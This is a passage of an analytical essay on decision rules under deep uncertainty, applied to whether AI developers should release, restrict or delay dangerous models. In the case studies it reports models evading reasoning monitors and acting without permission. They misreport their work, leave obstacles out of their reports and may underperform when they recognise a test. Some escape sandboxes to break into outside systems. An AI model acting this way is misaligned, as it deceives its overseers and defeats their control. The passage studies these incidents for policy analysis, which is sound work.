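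### Robust Decision Making

The best-known method built on this idea is Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed around 2000. Planners had long written stories about possible futures and tested their plans against them, but one leading guide recommended only two or three stories to keep the work manageable. The RAND researchers used computers to test plans against hundreds or thousands of futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would be consistent with their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

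The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Analysts and decision-makers propose some policies and build a computer model of their effects.
2. They give each uncertain quantity a plausible range and run every policy through many combinations of values.
3. They use an algorithm to find the conditions in which a policy fails.
4. They revise the policy, or invent a new one, and run the model again.
5. They compare what the remaining policies gain and give up, and the decision-makers choose.

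In an early application, David Robalino and Robert Lempert examined in 2000 whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two in a model where many different people and firms decided how much energy to use. They knew some quantities well, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, but knew others only as ranges, which left far too many possible combinations to test. They used a search algorithm to select 1,611 representative combinations, then concentrated on the five quantities that mattered most to the decision.

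The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and new technologies either became cheaper with wider use or were easier to judge once people had tried them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was best for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of these effects on technology. The combined policy was best when both probabilities were moderate or high. A government could use that map without agreeing on exact probabilities. Finally, they searched the full range of possibilities for cases that contradicted their recommendations.

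*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes a simpler example of revision, in flood protection. A first round of analysis might lead planners to a new arrangement of flood walls. They would add it to their options and repeat the analysis until they understood the main trade-offs.

The same process can be applied to the AI table with more invented numbers. Suppose the loss from restricting a dangerous model is proportional to the share of would-be attackers who get past the company's vetting, from 0 if none do to 100, the same as for full release, if all do. The table's −40 then corresponds to 40% getting through. With a floor of −50, Restrict fails whenever more than half get through, which is the sort of condition the algorithm would find.

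The company could revise the policy to cut off access once monitoring shows that 30% of attackers are getting through. If the cut-off prevents half of the harm, the loss never exceeds 50 and the policy always meets the floor. But if one harmless model in five triggered the cut-off by mistake and lost half its benefit, the average payoff in the harmless scenario would fall from 60 to 54. The board would then have to decide whether the protection was worth 6 points, which is much easier than deciding whether the model is dangerous.

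Analysts using the RAND method usually judge policies by regret rather than against a fixed floor. Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it has small regret over a wide range of plausible futures and under different views of what is valuable. They let decision-makers decide what counts as small. If the company accepted regrets of up to 50, Restrict would pass in both scenarios of the AI table, while Release and Delay would each pass in one. Unlike with minimax regret, the most extreme future alone doesn't determine the choice, because a policy can fail there and still be the most robust.

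The method's users don't claim that it replaces judgement. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust when experts are certain to be surprised. He wants analysts to use several models, keep learning and develop robust policies with the people they will affect.

### Signposts

The cut-off in the AI example is a signpost, an observable sign that planners choose in advance along with the policy change it will trigger. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy that requires emissions cuts but has a "safety valve" to keep them from becoming too expensive.

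Signposts allow a policy to be less cautious at the start, because the policy doesn't have to suit every future unchanged. But a signpost only works if it appears early enough for people to act on it. A warning about a model comes too late if the company has already published the weights.

Making a signpost less sensitive reduces false alarms but may leave no time to respond. Governments also keep much of the evidence about foreign AI programmes secret, so outsiders may learn of a danger only after it has arrived. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to an epidemic, where closing borders does the most good before anyone knows how serious the disease is. By the time there is a clear signal of danger from AI, intervention may no longer work.

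Kolt and colleagues also examined four prominent AI governance frameworks, from the United States, China and the EU. All four provided some way to make changes, but none specified what information would prompt them. It was unclear, for example, what the EU would need to learn before adding a use of AI to the AI Act's high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, since very detailed rules can't anticipate everything. Still, a rule that officials may revise whenever they like gives a company much less warning than a signpost does, and makes it easier for officials to put off a difficult decision.

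### Why settle for good enough?

A supporter of expected value can reply that a company should act on its best guess, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy. But the best policy for one guess may be terrible for others that the evidence doesn't rule out. If the company's best guess is a 35% chance of danger, Release has an expected value of 30 and Restrict has 25. At 60%, Release is worth −20 and Restrict is worth 0. Choosing Release over Restrict therefore gains 5 points if 35% is the right guess and loses 20 if 60% would have been better.

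Mogensen and Thorstad find that worry intuitive, and they extend it to maxmin expected utility, which ranks options only by their expected utility under the least favourable probabilities for each. Suppose two tax policies do about equally well when markets work perfectly and about equally badly when markets fail completely, but one does much better in between. Maxmin expected utility could still rank the other policy higher because it does slightly better when markets fail completely.

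None of this shows why a company should look for an option that is good enough under many probabilities of danger instead of the one that is best under the most probabilities. Martin Starr proposed the second approach in 1966 and called it the domain criterion. If every probability from 0 to 1 counts equally, Release has the highest expected value in the AI table over 40% of the range, Delay over 33% and Restrict over 27%, so Starr's rule selects Release.

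A slightly safer release plan might score 98 if the model is harmless and −90 if it is dangerous. If this plan is added, the two release plans split the low probabilities of danger between them. The original is best over 17% of the range, the safer one over 27%, Restrict over 23% and Delay over 33%. Adding a better release plan therefore makes Starr's rule switch to Delay.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which two similar candidates split the vote and let a third one win. Under approval voting, people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar candidates don't take votes from each other. Robust satisficing works the same way if it scores each option by the share of the probability range over which that option meets a fixed standard. If the standard is an expected value of at least 0, Restrict wins with or without the safer release plan. It meets the standard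 over 60% of the range, compared with 52% for the safer release plan and 50% for the original. Delay meets it only when danger is impossible.

This argument requires a fixed standard, so it counts against the RAND researchers' usual practice of measuring regret. A new option can raise the best available payoff in some future, which increases the regret of existing options and may make them unacceptable. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers don't want their choices to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad give less weight to that concern, and add that a fixed standard makes more sense for catastrophes. Runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and regret was therefore zero.

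They admit that the comparison with voting is an incomplete argument. Approval voting may be better than giving each voter one vote, but other voting systems might be better still, and some of them need no standard of acceptability.

### Hidden probabilities

Counting how often an option is good enough looks a lot like assigning probabilities. The last example gave equal weight to every probability of danger between 0 and 1. The average of those probabilities is 50%, and Savage argued that anyone who is uncertain about a probability in this way is committed to the average. If he is right, the company has a 50% probability of danger and could use it to maximise expected value.

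Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible solution. The evidence may be too vague to support any single figure, in which case the range doesn't contain exactly one correct figure, and the share of it that favours an option isn't a probability. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade. It also doesn't help an analyst who counts futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one of those futures will happen. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed an early robustness measure in 1972 and acknowledged that it was equivalent to equal weighting, with acceptable outcomes worth 1 and all others 0.

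Robust satisficing therefore shares a problem with equal weighting, because dividing the futures differently can change the number in which an option passes. The problem disappears when an option passes in every future. With a floor of −50, Restrict passes in both columns of the AI table, and would still pass in every column if either were split into a hundred.

### Simplified models

Another defence is that a decision-maker has only a simplified model of the world, and the policy that scores highest in the model may do so because of something the model gets wrong. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that, for this reason, it can make sense to aim for satisfactory results within a model, even for someone who ultimately wants the best results in the world.

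Suppose a company compares 20 release plans, each actually worth 50 points, using a model whose estimates are typically off by about 10 points in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 69. Choosing that plan does no harm here because the plans are equally good, but if the errors were larger for riskier plans, the company would tend to choose a risky one. A plan that performs acceptably under many assumptions is less likely to depend on a single mistake.

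Psychologists have found that simple rules sometimes predict better than complicated ones for a similar reason, since a complicated rule can fit chance patterns in past data. Mogensen and Thorstad mention these results only as a possible justification. Satisficing can also go wrong if the same error affects every simulated future. Someone who maximises expected value can correct for overestimates by lowering the highest estimates. The argument is a good reason to distrust the top score, but it doesn't establish that setting a minimum acceptable result is the best remedy.

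These methods have no track record for long-term policies because they are recent and their results may take decades to appear. Studies of Robust Decision Making have looked at how people use and perceive its tools, but they don't show that the resulting decisions turned out better.

### Is the floor arbitrary?

Supporters of expected value mainly object that a floor gives too much weight to a tiny difference. Suppose a fourth plan scores 1,000 if the model is harmless and −51 if it is dangerous. A floor of −50 excludes this plan in favour of Restrict, although the plan has the higher expected value unless the chance of danger is at least about 99%. The same floor also treats a score of −49 as no worse than −10.

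A floor isn't arbitrary if it marks the point where people can no longer cope. Hospitals in a region might, for example, be able to treat emergency patients by hand when a tenth of their computer systems fail, but not when half do. An economist could represent the extra deaths with payoffs that fall steeply at that point instead of a floor, but the company would then need probabilities to weigh those payoffs, and it adopted the floor because it had no probabilities.

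There is also a moral argument for setting a minimum acceptable result. Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which AI strategies a national leader may choose, and that leaders should weigh their own citizens' interests only within that limit. On this view, no benefit to one country, however large, justifies endangering everyone. This supports a minimum that rules out catastrophe, but probably not one that rules out ordinary commercial losses. The minimum also has to take probability into account, since almost any policy could end in catastrophe in some conceivable future.

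Critics of satisficing also worry that it permits people to choose a worse option when choosing a better one has no drawback. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest an easy fix, which is to treat the standard as necessary but not sufficient. The company can then discard dominated options and use other reasons to choose among the rest. In the AI table above, the deciding reason was which option had the best upside.

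### Radical optionality

Some AI policy proposals also aim to do acceptably well in many futures, but without using simulations. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building their ability to regulate later. They would spend almost unlimited public money on this, because AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did and nobody knows how. They argue the spending would be worthwhile even if there were a 95% chance of wasting it, which is an expected-value argument.

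They reject the strict precautionary principle, which would ban advanced AI until someone proved it safe, because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. They object less to the EU's version, which counts that harm too. They accept that the argument from catastrophe is sound in theory, but doubt that it favours restriction in practice, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue if democracies held back, and a powerful AI system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which is weak evidence about a technology they expect to be exceptional.

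Under their plan, a government would try to learn about a dangerous model before its release. Companies would report test results, auditors would check their safety measures, and a well-staffed public agency would test the models itself. Employees could warn officials without losing their jobs, even if the company had broken no law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported could find thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They write that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal in the United States but might have done serious harm.

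They also want companies to protect their weights from theft, since a company can delay a model only if nobody else already has it. They favour if-then rules, which take effect when a condition occurs and so work like signposts, but they warn against writing the conditions too rigidly. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

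The plan is less clear about what happens if a company insists on releasing a model that the government believes is dangerous. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents or entrench itself. Without such powers, or an if-then rule already in force, American officials might know about the danger but have little authority to stop the release. Winter and Bullock also note that Congress works slowly, with only 27 bills becoming law in 2023. Their approach therefore depends on legislators passing at least some conditional powers before officials need them.

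### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) addresses a different danger, which is that countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) might end up at war. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, while keeping as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it down.

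This is a strategy for rivalry between states, not a rule for releasing models. Applied to a dangerous release, it would favour making the country better able to withstand the harm over blocking the release. That would change the payoffs in the AI table. If better defences reduced the loss from releasing a dangerous model from 100 to 45, Release would meet a floor of −50, and its larger upside would make it the preferred option. But the defences would have to be in place before the release, and they are much easier to imagine against software attacks than against an engineered disease.

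### Simulating AI policy

A 2026 proposal would apply Robust Decision Making to AI governance. Its supporters would build a shared computer model that generates tens of thousands of futures, then adapt it for individual think tanks. The futures might differ in whether China blockades Taiwan, whether the island's chip factories survive and whether the United States has stockpiled chips. Think tanks would look for the futures in which their policies fail and prepare responses to signs that those futures are approaching. However, think tanks relying on the same model might all overlook the same danger.

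Officials would still have to decide whether to block a dangerous release, but the proposal would let them test rules for doing so, such as requiring restricted access until software companies have had 90 days to fix the flaws a model finds. They could see whether the rule fails mainly when vetting is weak, when repairs are slow or when a rival publishes a similar model first.

No full computational study of AI release policy appears to exist. The nearest work includes a RAND mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence, in which countries weigh the advantage of being first against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The results suggest that countries' incentives will continue to favour speeding up, but the model covers the pace of development, not who should get access to a finished AI system. A study of release would also need a believable account of how attackers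 and defenders respond to new tools. That account would have to start with assumptions about how people behave, whereas climate researchers can base much of their modelling on physics.

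## How developers have decided since 2019

Developers have made their release decisions without studies of that kind. Since 2019 they have restricted or delayed several models that they thought might be dangerous, and published some of their reasons. They rarely name a decision rule, so matching a decision to a rule is mostly interpretation. In the AI table, minimax regret, equal weights and expected value with a middling probability of danger all select Restrict, so a company that restricts a model could be following any of them, or none.

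### GPT-2

By February 2019 OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale, so it withheld the full model and published a much smaller one, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2, each larger than the last, over nine months. The smallest had 124 million parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. Between releases, university partners studied how terrorists might misuse the model, what biases it had and whether statistical methods could detect its text. OpenAI planned to use their findings, and its own observations of how people used the 774-million-parameter version, in deciding whether to release the full model.

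*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's aim in starting with a small version as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. This resembles an argument from option value. OpenAI couldn't recall a version after publishing its weights, but starting small kept the most important choice open while it learned. Under strict maximin, OpenAI would probably have published nothing, since even the small version could do some harm.

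By August OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions it had released. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. That month two graduate students with no background in language modelling produced a replica. Other developers had already released larger models by the time OpenAI released the full model in November, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

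When OpenAI looked for misuse, people had only had the smaller versions of the model, so finding none doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary. But by the end of the delay, the company was withholding a capability that a determined person could get elsewhere.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a blog post from the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, focused on the case for releasing the model because its author thought that side had received little thoughtful input. The author didn't claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it.

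### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Later decisions mostly concerned models that people use through the developer's servers, which gives the developer more ways to restrict them. In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing to launch its model Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy linked levels of dangerous ability to sets of safeguards. One set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and their weights harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on these safeguards before any of its models needed them.

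Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it hadn't established that it could, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported. It released the model to the public with ASL-3 safeguards rather than launch it with existing safeguards or hold it back until the tests were clearer. Anthropic explained that its policy let it err on the side of caution, and that it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold that required them.

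Anthropic chose safeguards as if the worse scenario were true, which resembles maximin. But a company that fully followed maximin would have delayed the model, because safeguards can fail.

The safeguards were also narrow, so most users gave up little. Suppose that in the AI table a narrow safeguard lowers the payoff from releasing a harmless model from 100 to 98, and cuts the loss from releasing a dangerous one from 100 to 40. Adding it raises expected value whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 3%. Minimax regret also favours adding it, because the largest regret from release is 30 with the safeguard and 90 without it.

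OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run commands and connect to a user's files. OpenAI rated the agent "High" for biological and chemical danger under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is High in this area if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card, its safety report on the launch, that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but was taking "a precautionary approach".

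The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some of them for experts to review. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying that releasing the model without such measures would have been deeply irresponsible. OpenAI used almost the same words to explain its rating of GPT-5.

In this case the developer did name a principle, though not a precise rule. Its reasoning matches the weak precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration rather than the strong version, which requires proof of safety.

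*ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the launch, criticized OpenAI's security standard for High models as vague and said outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. This is a serious problem for judging these decisions, because Restrict differs from Release only if the restrictions work, and here the public had to take much of that on trust.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. It published a 244-page report on the model without putting the model on sale, which it had never done before, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic also formed Project Glasswing, a group that included Amazon Web Services (AWS), to strengthen existing software against such tools. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the model as a gated research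 preview, with priority for people using it for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

The organisations in the project got restricted access, and release to everybody else was delayed. The apparent aim was to give defenders a head start, which has elements of minimax regret and option value. Giving defenders access keeps some of the benefit that a complete delay would lose, and each flaw they fix reduces the harm from a later release.

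In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public Mythos-level model with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests. It gave a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months before the release.

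Anthropic kept this arrangement for later versions. It states on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets the model with safeguards that block or limit risky work, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for broader access. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

The same page gives rare evidence of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes this small gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But it gives no Fable 5.2 score for its cybersecurity benchmarks, where the safeguards probably reduce performance much more.

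Vetting also gives whoever does it a lot of power. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly because auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Anthropic mostly runs its own verification programmes, but the US government has also influenced who gets access. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved it. Defenders whose work depended on the model could do little except wait.

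### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in an unreleased model, Astra. It gave the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
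- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. It now paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra had also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

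OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it improved the model's safeguards. When testers used known tricks to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other layers of protection for requests that got past the model, such as classifiers that look for misuse. It decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and began releasing Astra on 3 September. It reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders later.

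This looks most like robust satisficing. OpenAI set a standard for acceptable risk, worked on the model until it believed the standard was met, and then released as much of it as the standard allowed. An expected-value maximiser might have done the same, and OpenAI gave no probability that would help show which rule it followed.

After 1 September, OpenAI no longer doubted that Astra had the dangerous ability, so the open question was whether the safeguards would hold, both against attackers and against the model acting on its own. The evidence was mixed. In one set of tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found Astra more likely than two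 earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that, when testers told it to try, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI released it anyway, on the grounds that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. A model can meet that standard and still be unsafe, especially if it can do more damage than its predecessor when it misbehaves.

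### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had carried on with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint, part of the trade-off was between a model that persists when a task gets hard and one that stays within its authority.

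In this case the company chose Delay. Two features of the situation may explain why, though OpenAI didn't present them as its reasons.

Restricting access wouldn't have helped much. A company can block requests about hacking or admit only vetted security teams, but a model that misreports its own work is a problem for honest users doing ordinary tasks. The public also already had GPT-6 Astra, so the delay deprived users only of the newer version's improvements. Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little for further gains is easiest to meet when an earlier version is already available, and maximin, minimax regret and expected value can then all agree on Delay.

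OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On browser flaws made public between June and August, the new model ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tightened its default restrictions on cybersecurity in response to this increased capability. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met its High threshold for helping to improve AI systems.

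GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but its reports on its work were more likely to leave out obstacles it had met. This closely resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. Jain gave no figure for the bar in the press accounts, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell below it or how far GPT-6.2 rose above it.

### Capability thresholds as a decision rule

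Both companies' decisions about dangerous abilities follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The company describes a dangerous level of ability in advance, along with the safeguards a model at that level needs.
2. It tests each new model. If the model reaches the level, or the tests can't rule this out, the company applies the safeguards.
3. If it judges the remaining risk acceptable, it releases the model. Otherwise it waits until it has better safeguards.

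In step 2, the company treats "cannot rule out" as "yes". This amounts to ignoring the harmless column in the AI table. If the company did the same in step 3, it would always choose Delay, which is also the maximin choice.

But step 3 only requires the loss to be acceptable, and a floor of −50 leads to Restrict, as under robust satisficing. So a very pessimistic assumption about the model usually leads to restricted access. The waits have also become shorter. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months, Anthropic released a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview nine weeks after the preview, and OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks after its first warning about it.

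A company that uses a capability threshold doesn't have to estimate the chance of a disaster, which is why Koessler and colleagues preferred capability tests for most decisions. Like a numerical risk limit, the threshold also commits the company in advance, although the company can change it later, as both developers have done with their safety policies.

Developers still have to judge probabilities when they decide whether a danger has been "ruled out". Tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may find a better way to draw it out. A company that demanded complete certainty would have to apply its strictest safeguards to every model. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for protections above ASL-3 for Opus 4, so it must have judged the remaining doubt small enough to ignore. If two companies with the same test results disagree about how much doubt they can ignore,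 one will restrict a model that the other releases.

The tests may also become less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that it underperformed on biology tests for this reason, partly because OpenAI found little progress in its own tests while an outside group found large improvements. Differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement. If he is right, a model could score below a threshold while having the ability that the threshold describes.

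Forgone benefits play no part in the first two steps and count in the third only if several options are acceptable. Two models with the same skill at finding flaws would need the same safeguards, even if hospitals badly needed one and nobody had much use for the other.

A threshold also doesn't determine how strict the company should be once the risk is acceptable. Suppose it can choose between the Restrict option in the AI table, which scores 60 if the capability is safe and −40 if it is dangerous, and a stricter version that scores 45 or −30. Both meet a floor of −50. Expected value favours the stricter version only if the chance of danger is above 60%. Minimax regret favours the looser one, whose largest regret is 40 instead of 55. A company that looks only at its threshold has no reason to prefer either, and one that fears blame for an attack may pick the stricter version without counting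 the 15 points its users lose.

The same arithmetic can explain how a more capable model ends up less useful. Suppose the next model is better at attacks, so that in the dangerous scenario the looser restrictions would lose 60 points and the stricter ones 45. Only the stricter restrictions now meet the floor, so if the model is harmless, users get 45 points instead of 60. The looser restrictions would still have had the higher expected value at any chance of danger below 50%.

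Developers do consider benefits, but outside the formal procedure. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to expand access to Astra and reduce unnecessary interruptions. A company that sells a model has an interest in making it useful, but its revenue is a poor measure of the benefit to others. A hospital that never pays for the model may benefit greatly when someone else uses it to fix the hospital's software.

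### What restriction costs defenders

People who defend computer systems need to do many of the same things as attackers. A researcher often has to build a working attack to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a safeguard that checks only the request may not be able to distinguish that researcher from an attacker.

Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that they could also stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When it released GPT-6.2 in November, the company conceded that the tighter restrictions limited some legitimate research into software flaws. According to Infobae, it also said that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity tasks, so the release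 left unvetted defenders worse off.

That matters more if attackers are getting stronger. In December the Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* described a test on a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some British businesses' networks could be vulnerable and advised organisations to take old systems offline.

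AISI ran the test without the public version's safeguards, so the result supports both sides of the argument. It shows how much a defender could learn about a network for less than $200, and what an attacker could do for the same price without the restrictions.

Developers have responded by limiting access to vetted users. In August, OpenAI divided its Daybreak security programme into two tiers for approved users, Blue and Red (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). In November, it introduced a specialised model for finding flaws and developing fixes (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Anthropic has a similar verification programme.

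Unvetted organisations can benefit from these programmes too. If a vetted researcher finds a flaw in a popular browser and the maker fixes it, everyone who installs the update is safer. This helps much less with software that only one hospital uses, or with old systems whose makers no longer update them. The most permissive access can also be limited to a very small group. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for the smaller group it had approved for Daybreak Red.

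The Restrict row of the AI table allows for these losses with a payoff of 60 instead of 100. If restrictions shut out so many defenders that the payoff dropped to 30, Restrict's largest regret would be 70, and minimax regret would still select it over Release, whose largest regret is 90. The rule would switch to Release only if the payoff fell below 10. Expected value is more sensitive to this change. With a payoff of 30, Release would beat Restrict at any chance of danger below about 54%, up from 40% in the original table. Developers don't appear to have published how many legitimate users their safeguards turn away or how many attacks they prevent, so it is hard to say which payoff is more realistic.

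### Harm from models that nobody has released

A company that delays a model may keep training and testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a combination of models inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky software. The models used a software flaw to escape to the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the sandbox to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

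OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the models were in this respect more dangerous inside the company than they would have been as a restricted product.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its security. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would take about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It expected staff to pause any activity that triggered one of the most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

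Another escape followed on 20 September. An agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, exploited a weakness in the network settings and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. When it resumed training on 1 October, it cut off all internet access for those models.

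There had been other incidents. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Anthropic also disclosed cases in which its models had attacked outside systems or taken other unapproved actions.

These incidents show that delaying a release carries risk, but they don't make releasing the model any safer. A company has to train and test a model before releasing it, and will probably keep using it internally afterwards. Suppose training, testing and internal use add a loss of 30 in the dangerous scenario, whatever the company decides about release. The dangerous column of the AI table becomes −130 for Release, −70 for Restrict and −40 for Delay. Because the extra loss is the same for all three, the choice under maximin, minimax regret and expected value doesn't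 change.

However, a company with a fixed floor might change its decision. With a floor of −50, Delay passes but Restrict no longer does. The extra harm has nothing to do with public access, but it still counts toward the loss the company was prepared to accept.

It is more useful to add options that address the internal risk directly. For example, the company could stop all work on the model. If that option scored −20 in the harmless scenario, because of the lost research, and −10 in the dangerous one, maximin would select it over an ordinary delay. Minimax regret would still select Restrict, whose largest regret would be 60. Stopping all work would also halt research into making the model safer, which is presumably why OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved its projects to more secure systems in August.

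The company could instead contain the model better, which would reduce the loss under all three of the original options. OpenAI has mostly done this, but has found it difficult. When it set AI agents to attack its own training environments, they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. In early October, after training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

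## Whether the chance of catastrophe can be estimated well enough

When a developer writes that it can't rule out a dangerous capability, it has judged how much doubt it can ignore, but it hasn't given a probability of danger. With a reliable probability, there would be a strong case for using expected value over maximin or minimax regret, because those rules would ignore that information. Without one, an expected value calculation relies on a guess.

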